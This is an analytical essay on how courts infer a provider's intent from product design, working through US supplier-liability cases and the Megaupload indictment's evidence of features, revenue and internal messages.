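# Product design as evidence of intent: the Megaupload indictment and how to judge AI providers

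## How intent is inferred from a product

Companies that sell products or run online services sometimes face criminal charges or lawsuits over what their users do. The outcome then depends largely on what the people behind the company intended. Prosecutors and plaintiffs often try to prove intent with design evidence, meaning features of the product or its pricing. US prosecutors did this in 2012, when they charged the operators of Megaupload, a file-hosting site, with criminal copyright infringement. No US court has tried the case. Companies that run AI models now face similar arguments.

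Two services can have the same feature even though only one of them exists to serve crime, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell them apart.

Two California cases show the problem on a small scale. Early in 1965 a policewoman named Stella Weeks signed up with two telephone answering services, which took calls and messages for subscribers. She hinted to both that she was a prostitute and wanted secrecy. According to the California Court of Appeal in *People v. Lauria* (1967), the office manager at Louis Lauria's service assured her that it was discreet and agreed that she could collect her messages and pay in person without leaving an address. Theresa Roy, who ran the other service, not only took messages but put Weeks in touch with another woman, with whom Weeks then agreed to share profits, according to the same court in the companion case, *People v. Roy* (1967).

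Inspecting the two operators' switchboards would not have distinguished Roy from Lauria. The judges considered cases with evidence like that against Roy the simplest. They found proof that Lauria knew what some of his customers did, but none that he meant to further it, so they declined to revive an indictment that the trial court had set aside.

Courts nearly always have to infer intent from indirect evidence. The New Jersey Courts' *State of Mind* (1993), a model text for judges to read to juries, describes purpose, knowledge and other mental states as conditions of the mind that "cannot be seen", so jurors must infer them from a person's words, acts and circumstances. For a company, the closest evidence to a confession is its internal communications, the emails, chats and documents of the people who run it. Where those are missing or ambiguous, the case depends more on the product itself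 and on usage data, the records a service keeps of what its users do.

### What the operator has in mind

US law grades states of mind. The usual reference is the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. Suppose a woman runs an online marketplace where some sellers offer stolen bank-card numbers.

The operator acts with purpose if the trade in stolen cards is her "conscious object", for example if she adds a search filter for a card's issuing bank to attract more of it. She acts with knowledge if she would not mind the card sellers leaving but is aware that one shop deals in stolen numbers every day and keeps hosting it for the fee. She is wilfully blind if she believes that the shop is probably criminal and orders her staff never to open its listings so that she can avoid finding out. Under the Model Penal Code,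 awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes that it does not; the US courts' test for wilful blindness also requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth. She is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, for example if her security staff warn her that anonymous sign-up will probably bring in card thieves and she launches it anyway, hoping for the best.

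All four of these women could have the same anonymous sign-up page.

The state of mind a court must find depends on which meaning of "intent" applies. Crump's law review article on the word's many meanings distinguishes purpose, a conscious desire for the result, from knowledge, a fairly clear perception that the result will occur, combined with indifference to it. An accuser who needs to show only knowledge has much less to prove from a product's design.

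### Three ways to answer for someone else's wrong

Conspiracy is an agreement to commit an offence, together with an act by at least one of the parties to carry it out, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). The agreement can be tacit, but it must exist, and a supplier who merely sells to criminals may not have made one.

Aiding and abetting means intentionally helping another person commit a crime or wrong, and requires no agreement. *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, requires the helper to take an affirmative step to further the offence and to intend to make it easier. Failing to stop other people's crimes rarely qualifies.

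Contributory liability is civil liability for one's part in another's infringement, for instance of a copyright. In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* that a provider, the company that runs a service and decides on its design, is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement (inducement) or that the service has no substantial lawful use (a tailored service). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought this test too narrow. In her view, courts should also apply ordinary aiding-and-abetting law, which sometimes lets them infer intent from near-certain knowledge.

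A criminal case demands more proof than a civil one because a conviction can take away a person's liberty, and imprisoning innocent people is considered worse than letting some guilty people go. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. This makes a large difference when jurors infer intent. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025) instructs criminal jurors that if the circumstances reasonably fit both a guilty and an innocent state of mind, they must find the guilty one not proved. A civil jury weighing the same two explanations may choose the more likely one. An indictment requires only probable cause, a lower standard than for either verdict, and it remains a set of allegations until a trial.

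The line between the two settings can blur when a civil plaintiff has to show that the defendant took part in a crime. Justice Clarence Thomas raised this in a concurrence to the Smith & Wesson decision, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints at length. He worried that such a suit makes companies litigate their criminal guilt without the protections a criminal defendant has.

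### From a feature to an intention

An argument from design to intent has four steps:

1. The product has a certain feature.
2. The feature serves unlawful use better than lawful use.
3. The makers knew this.
4. They kept the feature because of it.

"Design features as evidence of intent" is shorthand for this way of arguing, not the name of a legal test.

Any of the steps can fail. At the first step, an investigator may misdescribe the feature, or may treat it as a decision when nobody made one, as with a default setting in software that the company bought. The second step fails if lawful users want the feature just as much. The judges in *Lauria* refused to infer anything from a woman receiving many calls at odd hours, because nurses, night-club entertainers and photographic models did too. The third step fails if the makers did not have the information. A pattern of abuse can look obvious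 to someone who has spent a year collecting examples, even if the people who designed the product never learned of it.

The fourth step is usually the hardest. The first three, even if they all hold, establish only knowledge, so proof of purpose depends on the fourth. Makers who know that criminals like a feature may keep it because honest customers pay for it, because removing it would be expensive, or because every competitor has it. Lauria told the police that he tolerated the prostitutes on his board as long as they paid their bills, which is a rather damning admission that he knew about them but hardly a statement that he wanted more of them.

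The argument also needs all four steps to be true, so even if each is fairly probable, the conclusion can still be more likely false than true. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that proof of a conspiracy has to be circumstantial, but warned against "piling inference upon inference".

The strength of a feature as evidence of intent is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the feature is if the provider intends misuse than if it does not. A site meant to host stolen films would probably offer password-protected download links, but so would a site for sharing wedding photographs, and an observer who finds such links learns almost nothing about which kind of site it is. A feature that a criminal service needs and that honest services almost never have is much stronger evidence. Weighing a feature therefore requires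 knowing what honest services of the same kind do, as well as studying the accused service.

### Sugar and morphine

Two cases about suppliers, both older than any software, remain the best models for this reasoning.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to decide whether people who sold supplies to illegal distillers had joined the distillers' conspiracy. About twenty-two illegal stills had operated within fifty miles of Utica, New York, in 1937 and 1938. Joseph Falcone, a sugar dealer, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar between March and mid-September 1937 and sold them to three wholesale grocers, who supplied the distillers. He did far more business while the stills were running than before or after. Alberico, a partner in one of the grocery firms, bought more than half a million pounds of sugar in the first three months of 1937.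 His purchases collapsed when officials raided the stills in April and recovered when distilling picked up in September. A witness also overheard him refuse one distiller credit because "your business is too risky".

This is good evidence of knowledge against at least some of the sellers, and the appeals judges assumed that all five knew where their goods ended up. They still reversed the convictions. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed, but on a narrow ground. A seller can know that a customer distils illegally without knowing that he is conspiring with others, and a person who does not know of a conspiracy cannot belong to it. The government had conceded that it could not show an agreement between the sellers and the buyers themselves. The Justices decided nothing beyond that, so *Falcone* does not mean that a supplier who knows of a customer's crime is always safe.

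Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, argued for that reading three years later and lost. One of its customers, Dr John Tate, practised in a South Carolina community of about 2,000 people and supplied morphine to addicts and dealers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. In late 1939 the company was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine.

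The company's sales methods mattered as much as the quantities it sold. Many competitors listed morphine in lots of 100 tablets at most, while Direct Sales listed lots of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 and offered fifty percent discounts on narcotics. In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source of supply, and asked it to stop listing the 5,000-tablet lot. The company dropped that lot but kept the other two. When Tate ordered 1,000 half-grain and 100 quarter-grain tablets on one form in 1939, the company shipped the 1,000 and advised him to reorder the rest on a separate form. It also attached a red sticker suggesting that he anticipate his future needs and take advantage of the discounts. He ordered another 1,000 three days later. In 1940 the Bureau suggested eliminating the discounts. The company did so, but lowered its net price by the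 same amount.

Lot sizes and discounts are effectively design evidence, and the four steps hold here. The offers were printed in the catalogue. They served unlawful buyers better than lawful ones, because advertising and bargains can barely increase the lawful demand for opiates, whereas low prices bring in new lawful customers for sugar. The Bureau's warning and Tate's orders showed what the company knew. The company twice made the change the Bureau asked for but preserved most of the effect of its old practice, which is hard to explain unless it wanted the sales.

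The Justices also came close to stating the likelihood ratio in words when they reasoned that bulk sales, high-pressure selling and sudden jumps in a customer's orders might be innocuous for ordinary goods but conclusive for restricted ones. Honest merchants sell sugar in all these ways, but not morphine. Most features of online services are more like sugar, since no law restricts who may offer a search box or a private link.

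One figure in the case is weaker evidence than it looks. Of 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offences, about 27 percent were customers of Direct Sales, although doctors could choose among more than 1,350 wholesalers. But the wholesalers differed in size, and a cheap mail-order house probably had many small-town doctors as customers. To settle the matter, we would need to compare that 27 percent with the company's share of doctors who were never convicted, which the opinion does not give.

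Even for morphine, the Court did not treat knowledge as enough. It allowed "fairly broad latitude" to a seller who keeps supplying a customer he knows to be a criminal, as long as he does nothing to stimulate the purchases. But caring only about money does not protect a supplier. In *United States v. Pecoraro*, another 1940 case about illegal distilling, a seller named Gross had failed to report his sales to distillers. The judges accepted that he only wanted his profits. But reporting the sales would have ended the business, so he had to shield his buyers to keep it, and this gave him a stake in their venture.

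In *Lauria*, the California Court of Appeal tried to draw a general rule from *Falcone* and *Direct Sales*. Under that rule, a court may infer intent when a supplier knows about the criminal use and has a special interest in it. One sign of such an interest is inflated charges. The court cited an Englishman who rented a room to a prostitute from nine in the evening until two in the morning at a grossly inflated rate. Other signs are a service with no legitimate use, such as a racing wire that only bookmakers needed, and a volume of business far beyond any lawful demand. The prosecution showed none of these against Lauria, who said that nine or ten prostitutes used his answering service.

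The judges added a second route, the gravity of the crime. An operator who knew that kidnappers were using his lines to extort ransom might be liable on knowledge alone. This is less clearly an inference about the operator's mind, because the judges explained it by saying that people have a stronger duty to dissociate themselves from felonies than from petty offences. Almost everybody would cut off a kidnapper, so an operator who doesn't arguably reveals more about himself than one who tolerates prostitution, but he may be equally indifferent to both. The judges left open whether knowledge would be enough for every felony.

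## Megaupload's features and revenue, as the indictment reads them

From 2005 until January 2012, Megaupload let people upload files and share them through links. The company advertised 50 million visits a day and claimed to account for four percent of all internet traffic. On 5 January 2012 a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted its founder, Kim Dotcom, six colleagues and two companies. When the Justice Department (2012) announced the charges later that month, it described a business model "expressly designed to promote uploading of the most popular copyrighted works". On 16 February prosecutors replaced the indictment with a longer, superseding indictment, whose claims are still allegations. It raised the number of counts from five to thirteen.

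Most of the features that prosecutors cited look ordinary, and critics had an innocent explanation for nearly all of them. *Megaupload Details Raise Significant Concerns About What DOJ Considers Evidence*, on the technology-policy blog Techdirt, and *Copyrights*, an opinion piece by Jon Healey in the Los Angeles Times, responded to the first indictment in January 2012. *Affidavit of Lawrence Lessig* (2015) gave the most detailed legal defence. Lessig, a Harvard law professor, swore it on 14 September 2015 for an extradition hearing in New Zealand, as RNZ's *Harvard professor says Dotcom allegations lack merit* (2015) confirmed that week. The defendants' lawyers had retained him, and he took his description of the technology largely from an FBI interview with Mathias Ortmann, Megaupload's chief technical officer and one of the accused.

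### How the site worked

Anyone could upload a file, even without an account. Megaupload stored it and gave the uploader a unique link, and the uploader decided who received that link. People who followed it reached a page where they could download the file for free or buy a premium membership. Membership cost from a few dollars for a day to about $260 for a lifetime and removed most of the restrictions on free users. A sister site, Megavideo, played videos in the browser.

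Megaupload offered no public catalogue of its files. Strangers found them through third-party linking sites, which collected links to films, music and television programmes. A photographer could use the same tools to send a couple their wedding pictures, so the prosecutors had to show that the company had designed its service for the linking sites' visitors rather than for people like the photographer.

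### Where the money came from

Prosecutors estimated that subscriptions brought in more than $150 million over the site's life and advertising more than $25 million. They emphasized the advertising. Every download page carried ads, so popular files earned the company more than obscure ones. Prosecutors argued that because few users paid for membership, the company needed as many downloads as possible, which they considered inconsistent with private storage.

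But if we take the two estimates at face value, advertising brought in $25 million of the company's $175 million in income, or about a seventh. Any explanation of what the company wanted also has to account for the rest of its income.

Prosecutors can reply that subscriptions also depended on downloads, because people paid to download faster and to watch without interruption. That is plausible, but members also got storage exempt from the deletion periods that applied to everyone else. The totals don't show which of these benefits subscribers were paying for, though payment records might. For example, if most people bought their membership from the download page of a file somebody else had uploaded, that would suggest they were paying for downloads.

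The advertisements are weak evidence because almost every free service earns more when more people use it. Techdirt objected that much of the indictment rested on the assumption that a company that encourages more use must be encouraging infringement.

### Deleting files that nobody downloaded

If an anonymous user uploaded a file and nobody downloaded it for 21 days, Megaupload deleted it. Free members had 90 days.

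The Justice Department alleged that the company had structured the site this way to discourage the vast majority of users from long-term or personal storage. Someone who backs up family photographs may not download them until a hard disk fails years later. Under this rule the photographs would be long gone by then, while a pirated film that thousands of people wanted would stay on the site indefinitely.

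Techdirt replied that backup is not the only lawful reason to use a file host. People also use one to send files too large for email, and once the recipient has the file, nobody needs the copy on the server. The image host Imgur may also delete pictures that nobody has viewed for a long time. Such rules also have an ordinary commercial reason, since idle files take up disk space that free users don't pay for.

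The rule is good evidence that Megaupload did not offer its free users a backup service, but it does little to show whether the company wanted piracy, because an honest service for sending large files would have reason to adopt the same rule.

The usage data has the same limitation. According to the superseding indictment, at most 5.86 million of Megaupload's 66.6 million registered users, or about 9 percent, had ever uploaded a file, so the rest could not have been storing anything in their accounts. The company had advertised more than 150 million registered users, which would have made the share of uploaders about 4 percent. Nine percent would be absurdly low for a backup service. But on a site where people publish videos, nearly everyone watches and few people upload, even if every video is lawful. To learn anything about piracy from the figure, we would need to compare it with the share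 of uploaders at legitimate sites that distribute files to the public.

The percentage also leaves out people who uploaded without an account, and it counts users rather than revenue. If only a small fraction of users paid, many of those who paid could have been among the 9 percent who uploaded.

Lessig drew the opposite conclusion from another number in the prosecutors' file. Roughly 42 percent of the 14.9 million distinct video files on Megaupload's US servers, or more than six million, had never been viewed. He offered these as an example of backups. If he was right, they represented a very large amount of lawful use.

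But a video that nobody has viewed may also be a pirated film that nobody wanted, or an extra copy of one that people watched elsewhere. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the site's rule of deleting idle files after 21 or 90 days, since millions of unviewed videos were still there. They may have belonged to paying members or been recent uploads. People may have downloaded them without playing them on the site, or the company may not have enforced its rule strictly. Records of each file's age, owner and downloads would help settle this, and they would be much better evidence of how people used the site than the deletion rule is.

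### Paying for popular files

Megaupload paid people whose files attracted many downloads, under a scheme called Uploader Rewards. At the scheme's launch in 2005, the company offered one dollar per thousand downloads, plus cash bonuses for the most successful uploaders. It changed the rates in 2006 and had another version in 2011. According to Lessig, Megaupload calculated the payments by formula and made them when an uploader's downloads reached preset totals.

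The prosecutors reason that strangers download famous films and albums far more often than holiday videos, so a company that pays uploaders by the download will attract people who upload famous works, usually without owning the rights. At the 2005 rate, an uploader needed a million downloads to earn $1,000, not counting bonuses. Few people could get that many with something they had made themselves.

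Techdirt pointed out that viral videos are popular without infringing, and argued that paying users for popularity should never count as evidence of infringement. That seems too strong. The payment may be innocent on a site where most popular files are lawful, but it is more suspicious if the operator knows that most of them aren't. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the morphine discounts in *Direct Sales*. An honest company that pays for popular uploads can also protect itself in an obvious way, by checking that the people it pays own what they upload.

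Lessig also argued for the defence that the scheme excluded files larger than 100 megabytes, which he took as a measure to deter video, since video files tend to be larger. This is evidence against the prosecutors' reading, because a company that wanted to pay for pirated films would seem to have no reason to exclude most of them. But uploaders can split a film into smaller files, and the limit doesn't exclude e-books, songs or many albums, which prosecutors also accused the site of distributing. How much the limit helps the defence depends on whether the company enforced it and whether it paid for split films.

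His other argument was about conspiracy, which requires an agreement. He compared the rewards to retail sales. A shop that sells the same goods to the same customer every week has not joined whatever the customer is planning, and regular, standard payments do not imply that it has. The comparison is imperfect because here the company was paying the uploaders, and it chose to reward them for downloads by strangers. The standard payments may therefore be decent evidence of what the company hoped uploaders in general would do, even if they don't prove an agreement with any one uploader.

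The Justice Department also alleged that the company paid users it specifically knew were uploading infringing files. Proving this would make the innocent explanation very hard to maintain, but the proof would have to come from payment records and staff messages about particular uploaders, because the scheme's terms don't show what the company knew. Healey also expected the prosecutors' evidence of intent to start with the cash rewards.

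### The 72-minute limit

Visitors without a paid membership could watch only 72 minutes of a video on Megavideo, which is shorter than nearly all feature films. Prosecutors saw the limit as a way to sell subscriptions, because a viewer near the end of a film would be unusually willing to pay to finish it.

The Los Angeles Times article presented the limit as one of several steps that made infringement harder. Someone who cannot watch the end of a pirated film may rent it instead. But the company removed the limit for anyone who paid, which suggests that its purpose was not to prevent piracy.

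A better innocent explanation is that long videos use more bandwidth, which costs money, so a site that has to ration its free service might reasonably cut viewers off after an hour or so. Lawful videos such as lectures, concerts and full football matches can also run past 72 minutes.

Still, the 72-minute limit is evidence of what visitors were watching. If a site carried mainly short clips made by its users, a limit of 72 minutes per video would almost never interrupt anyone and would sell almost no memberships. Such a limit makes commercial sense only if many visitors watch something longer, most obviously feature films. To set it, the company would have had to know its audience's habits, but it need not have intended piracy. The inference would be stronger with records of what people were watching when they paid, and weaker if the limit applied to an evening's total viewing, because people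 watching short clips would then reach it too.

### No search function and an incomplete Top 100

Megaupload had no search function for the public. It published a "Top 100" list of files, but the list did not show the most downloaded files. Prosecutors alleged that the company removed popular infringing works from the list to make the site look more legitimate and to keep copyright owners from seeing what was driving its traffic. The linking sites already sent visitors to those works, so Megaupload could keep the traffic without advertising the files itself. Megavideo did have a search function, but the company allegedly filtered copyrighted works out of the results.

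This is the weakest part of the prosecutors' argument from design, because they would have had a case whether or not Megaupload had a search engine and a list of popular files. According to Techdirt, courts had already counted a search engine as part of the evidence that a site induced infringement, and had counted a list of popular files in the case against IsoHunt, a site for finding files to download. A cautious lawyer in 2010 could have advised an honest company to remove both. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that Megaupload had once had a search feature, and thought several of the steps in the indictment appeared designed to reduce piracy rather than encourage it.

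A missing search box is almost no evidence of intent, because it is about as likely on an honest file host as on a pirate one. A pirate host might leave search out to hide its contents, and an honest one might do so because its users' files are private. Nobody expects to search a stranger's files on Dropbox, the file-storage service. Having a search function and lacking one can't both be evidence of guilt unless some other feature distinguishes pirate hosts from honest ones, and then that feature would be the evidence.

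To edit infringing files out of a Top 100 list, someone has to recognise them. Lessig maintained that Megaupload could not reliably tell which uploads were infringing, which were authorised, and which were fair use, meaning copying that US copyright law allows without permission. That may be true of the roughly 206 million distinct files that users had uploaded by January 2012, but it is harder to believe about the hundred most popular ones if the company was already sorting through them.

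The editing may have been crude, however. Someone could remove anything with a film's name in it from a publicity list, and a mistake would do no harm. Deleting a customer's file on the same basis is more serious, because a mistake destroys something the customer was entitled to store. So the list is fairly good evidence that the company knew its most popular files were probably infringing, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to host them.

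### One stored copy and many links

When someone uploaded a file, Megaupload's software calculated an MD5 hash from its contents. A hash is a short string of characters that is the same for identical files and normally changes if the file changes even slightly. If the hash matched that of a file already on the servers, the company kept only one copy but gave the new uploader a separate link to it.

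The technique is called deduplication, and its purpose is to save disk space. Lessig and Techdirt both pointed out that Dropbox used it too. It would be unreasonable to infer anything about a company's intentions from its use.

Megaupload gave large copyright owners an Abuse Tool, with which they could report links to their works and have the site disable them automatically. Suppose a hundred people had uploaded the same copy of a film. Megaupload would store it once and issue a hundred links. If the studio entered one of those links into the tool, that link would stop working, but the other ninety-nine would still lead to the film.

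Prosecutors alleged that this was deliberate and deceptive. They built five counts of wire fraud on the claim that the company had misled copyright owners into thinking it had removed access to their works. Healey also mentioned an allegation that the company itself created duplicate links so that a film would stay available after its owner had reported one of them. If that is true, the duplicates did not come only from users uploading the same material.

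There is a reasonable case for removing only the reported link, because the right to use a file depends on who is using it and for what. In Techdirt's example, an infringer and an authorised distributor upload the same file. If the owner complains about the infringer and the site deletes the stored copy, the authorised version disappears too. Lessig mentioned people keeping backups of works they had bought, and educational organisations using a work for critical commentary. A copyright owner who reports one link does not know about these other users.

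These examples are more convincing for some files than for others. Record companies did send out promotional music through file hosts, as Techdirt noted, so a song could easily have both lawful and unlawful links. Probably few people had permission to upload a film that had not yet reached cinemas. Instead of disabling only one link or deleting the file, the site could have kept the copy for people who stored it privately and disabled the links that thousands of strangers were using. It could have identified those links from their download counts, without a perfect judgment about copyright.

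Even so, the law was unsettled on whether a company had to delete the underlying file or could remove only the links to it. Techdirt reported that MP3tunes, an online music locker, had to delete the file in a civil case, but still described the question as somewhat open. A company could have read the law in its own favour and removed only links without wanting to deceive anyone.

Megaupload's statements to copyright owners therefore matter more than what the software did. The company kept its word if it promised to disable the link that the owner entered, but if it promised to remove the film, it lied every time it left the other ninety-nine links working. An honest host may have good reasons for keeping the file, but no good reason to pretend that the file is gone. Lessig's main answer to the fraud counts did not dispute this. He argued that the company's money came from advertisers and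 subscribers, whom nobody had deceived, and that wire fraud requires the deceived person to be the one who loses money or property. Even if he was right about the offence, the alleged deception would still be evidence of what the company wanted.

### Matching hashes against child abuse material

Megaupload also used its hashes to identify known child abuse material and stop people from uploading it again, but it did not do the same with pirated films. Prosecutors cited this as proof that the company could block infringing files and chose not to.

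They were right about the technical means, at least for identical copies. Once a studio had reported a film, the company could have added its hash to a list and rejected every later upload of the same file. But Techdirt answered that the law treats the two kinds of material differently. Child abuse images are illegal whoever holds them, so a match is enough for a host to act on. A match on a film identifies the film, but even better hashing could not show whether the uploader has a licence.

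Blocking by hash would also have missed altered copies, since compressing a film slightly differently, or adding a second of black at the end, produces a file with another hash. Universal Music set more ambitious conditions for even discussing a licence with Megaupload. It wanted fingerprint filtering, which recognises the music itself, text filters for unreleased titles, a limit on downloads of each file, faster removals, and the termination of repeat infringers' accounts. Techdirt noted that, of these demands, the law required only action against repeat infringers, and argued that declining to do more should not count as evidence of wrongdoing.

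The Los Angeles Times article made the same criticism of a broader allegation, that Megaupload had made no significant effort to find infringing users or files. Several federal courts had held that online companies don't have to police their services, and that copyright owners must alert them to infringement. In *Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court had allowed a failure to filter out infringing material to count as evidence of intent, but only alongside other evidence.

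I don't think the selective use of hashes is worthless as evidence, but it mainly shows priorities.

### The copyright safe harbour

Many of these arguments are based on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a US statute that gives online services a safe harbour, or defence, against civil claims over infringing material that their users store. To qualify, a service has to register an agent to receive complaints, remove infringing material when a copyright owner reports it, and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers. It does not have to search its servers for unreported infringements. Copyright owners therefore do most of the work of finding pirated files, which explains why a company might respond to each notice and do nothing else.

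Whether Megaupload met the safe harbour conditions is disputed. Lessig wrote that it had accepted notices from the beginning, had registered an agent in October 2009 and had terminated repeat infringers, though he relied on Ortmann for the last point. The Justice Department alleged that it had failed to terminate known infringers and had complied only selectively with its removal obligations. Techdirt, generally critical of the indictment, thought it likely that the company had ignored some notices, and saw the daily limit on removals through the Abuse Tool as a point against it. Techdirt also acknowledged some evidence that the owners had uploaded infringing files themselves, which the safe harbour does not cover.

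The defendants' lawyers at first claimed that the safe harbour also protected the company from criminal liability. Lessig wrote that it was a defence only in civil cases, a reversal that The Trichordist's *Lessig Defends Dotcom as Extradition Hearing Begins* (2015) called "notable". He thought this helped the defendants. He argued that Congress had never made it a crime to contribute to other people's infringement, so a criminal safe harbour would have nothing to protect against. He also argued that prosecutors could not turn a failure to meet the safe harbour's conditions into an offence, since a company that fails them only loses a defence. Hartline and Carrington's *Let's Get Real About Kim Dotcom* (2015) disputes his reading of the charges and argues that the indictment clearly alleges felony copyright infringement.

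The safe harbour still bears on intent, because criminal copyright infringement has to be wilful. Most federal courts take this to mean that the defendant intentionally violated a legal duty he knew he had. Lessig cited the case of Moran, a video rental owner who copied tapes he had bought because he thought the law allowed backups. He was wrong about the law, but the court held that he could not be guilty. Stanford CIS applied the same reasoning to argue that Megaupload's managers did not act wilfully if they honestly believed they met the conditions of the safe harbour, even if they were mistaken.

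Megaupload's compliance features are hard to interpret from the outside. A company would have a registered agent, a removal tool and terms of use that prohibit infringement whether it believed in following the law or only wanted to look as though it did. The managers' messages are better evidence of what they believed than the removal tool is.

### Ranking the features

Prosecutors mostly compared Megaupload with a private storage service, and by that standard nearly everything about it looks wrong. The deletion rule, the advertisements, the rewards and the small share of users who uploaded all show that its business was distributing files to many people. But honest companies also do this, so prosecutors needed to identify features that distinguish a pirate distributor from an honest one.

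This also means that a long list of suspicious features can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three features are each three times as probable at a pirate host as at an honest one. If they were independent, all three together would be twenty-seven times as probable. But if they all follow from one decision to make money from popular downloads, the second and third add very little to the evidence from the first.

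Judged by how well they make the separation, and leaving the staff's messages aside, I would rank them roughly as follows, strongest first:

1. **The Abuse Tool**, if the company really told copyright owners that their works were gone. Without the false assurance, it would belong near the bottom of the list.
2. **Uploader Rewards.** Honest sites also pay for popularity, but paying strangers by the download without checking their rights is a good way to attract pirates. Proof that the company knowingly paid infringers would move this to the top.
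3. **The 72-minute limit**, which would have earned little on a site without feature-length videos.
4. **The edited Top 100.** It suggests that the company could recognise infringing files, but an honest company might also have kept them off the list.
5. **Hash matching against child abuse material only.** The legal difference between the two kinds of material explains most of it.
6. **Deletion of idle files**, which any free service for sending large files might adopt.
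7. **Advertisements on download pages.** These are so common among free services that they separate almost nothing.
8. **The missing search function**, which has a likelihood ratio close to one and might even favour the defence, given how courts had treated sites that offered search.

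## Megaupload's internal messages and what courts have made of them

Because almost every feature of Megaupload has an innocent explanation, prosecutors relied heavily on what the people who ran the site wrote to each other. The superseding indictment quotes years of emails and chats, many between co-founders Dotcom, Ortmann and Bram van der Kolk, who was also the head programmer. A message can show why someone kept a feature, which the feature itself rarely does. But many of the quoted messages prove only that the writer knew about piracy, and some prove little.

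### The list of reward payments

In February 2007 van der Kolk emailed Ortmann a list headed "reward payments", proposing sums for users in the Uploader Rewards scheme and describing what each had uploaded. He proposed paying one user $100 for an account that contained more than ten popular "DVD rips" (films copied from discs), along with pornography and pirated software. In a second list that month he wrote of another uploader: "still some illegal files but I think he deserves a payment".

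The lists show that the company knew whom it was paying in these cases, which the terms of the scheme alone did not show. They also weaken Lessig's claims that a formula set the payments and that the 100-megabyte limit deterred video. Someone had evidently looked through the accounts before proposing a sum. Van der Kolk noted that the first user's films were "split files" but still proposed paying him. If the limit already applied in 2007, the company was letting uploaders get around it.

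These messages show encouragement as well as knowledge. A company that pays someone it knows is uploading pirated films is encouraging him to upload more, much as Direct Sales encouraged Dr Tate to order more morphine.

The defence can argue that a few hundred dollars in early 2007 is weak evidence about the company in 2011, since most of its growth came later. Prosecutors therefore need evidence that the practice continued. One example in the superseding indictment is a user identified as VV. The NZ Herald reported that VV uploaded 16,950 files to Megavideo and was the target of 85 takedown notices from a single copyright holder over four years. The films he uploaded, including *Ratatouille* and *Ocean's Thirteen*, drew 34 million views and earned him $3,400 in rewards over two years.

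That is about ten cents per thousand views, so the money may not have been much of an incentive. The 85 notices are more important, because a company that closes the accounts of repeat infringers would have closed this one long before the 85th. An innocent explanation is still possible if different staff handled complaints and payments and neither group saw the other's records. But in 2007, at least, the man proposing the payments noted the illegal files himself.

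### Removing links and losing money

In April 2009 Dotcom complained to van der Kolk and Ortmann that they had deleted links after a mass report from Mexico that listed 14,000 links. He wrote that he had told them many times not to delete links reported in bulk by "insignificant sources", and that the company had "lost significant revenue because of it".

In the lines that prosecutors quote from the email, Dotcom objected to how unimportant the sender was and how much money the deletions had cost. He did not question whether the reports were correct. The email would help his defence if he had, because copyright owners often generate such reports automatically, and a file host might reasonably want to check a sample before breaking 14,000 of its customers' links.

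In another exchange that year, Ortmann and Dotcom discussed the daily limit on removals through the Abuse Tool, which let large copyright owners disable links. Warner Bros. wanted a higher limit. Ortmann reported that a quick check suggested the studio was removing material it owned. He recommended agreeing, because "we can afford to be cooperative at current growth levels". Dotcom accepted an increase but did not want to allow unlimited removals.

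Ortmann's message makes it much less likely that the limit was a precaution against careless or malicious deletions, because he had checked that the deletions were legitimate and still discussed the limit in terms of growth. But the company did raise the studio's limit, and a jury would hear that too.

Someone who leaves infringing links up for the revenue may have a stake in protecting piracy even if he does not care about it for its own sake, just as Gross had a stake in protecting the illegal distillers he sold to in *Pecoraro*. Dotcom's complaint is better evidence of such a stake than the site's advertisements, because it connects the removal of particular reported links to a loss of income.

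### The 2010 search warrant

In June 2010 a federal court in Virginia issued a search warrant for files on servers that Megaupload rented from a hosting company. The investigators were pursuing another site, NinjaVideo, which linked to pirated films. The warrant identified 39 infringing copies of films. Ortmann found them by their hashes and noted that more than 2,000 users had uploaded the same files. More than a year later, 36 of the 39 were still on Megaupload's servers.

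At first sight this is worse for the company than ignoring a studio's complaint, because a takedown notice may be mistaken, but here a court had approved a search for specific films and the company's chief technical officer had located them.

Megaupload's lawyers answered that the company had left the files alone to cooperate with the government, which had wanted the warrant kept confidential, and to avoid destroying evidence or alerting the people under investigation. In their view, prosecutors were now using that cooperation against the company.

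This is a reasonable explanation for keeping the files. It explains less well why the company let the public go on downloading them, since it could have preserved a copy and disabled the links. Disabling 2,000 users' links might have warned the suspects, but US authorities seized NinjaVideo's web address within days of the warrant, and its operators would have known about the investigation from then on. Still, a nervous company might well do nothing until investigators told it that it could disable the links. It would be more informative to know whether Megaupload ever asked them than how many films it kept.

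The episode also shows that Megaupload could use a file's hash to find every user who had uploaded it. So the company could have found the other links to a file when the Abuse Tool disabled only the one a studio had entered.

### Hiding the films

The edited Top 100 list and the missing search function were two of the hardest features to interpret. Prosecutors cite a message for each.

In October 2009 staff exchanged instructions about what should appear in the Top 100. Someone had therefore decided what to leave out, which makes it hard to maintain that the list was merely out of date or badly compiled by a program. The company may have wanted to hide its most popular files from copyright owners, or to avoid advertising piracy, but in either case it knew what the files were.

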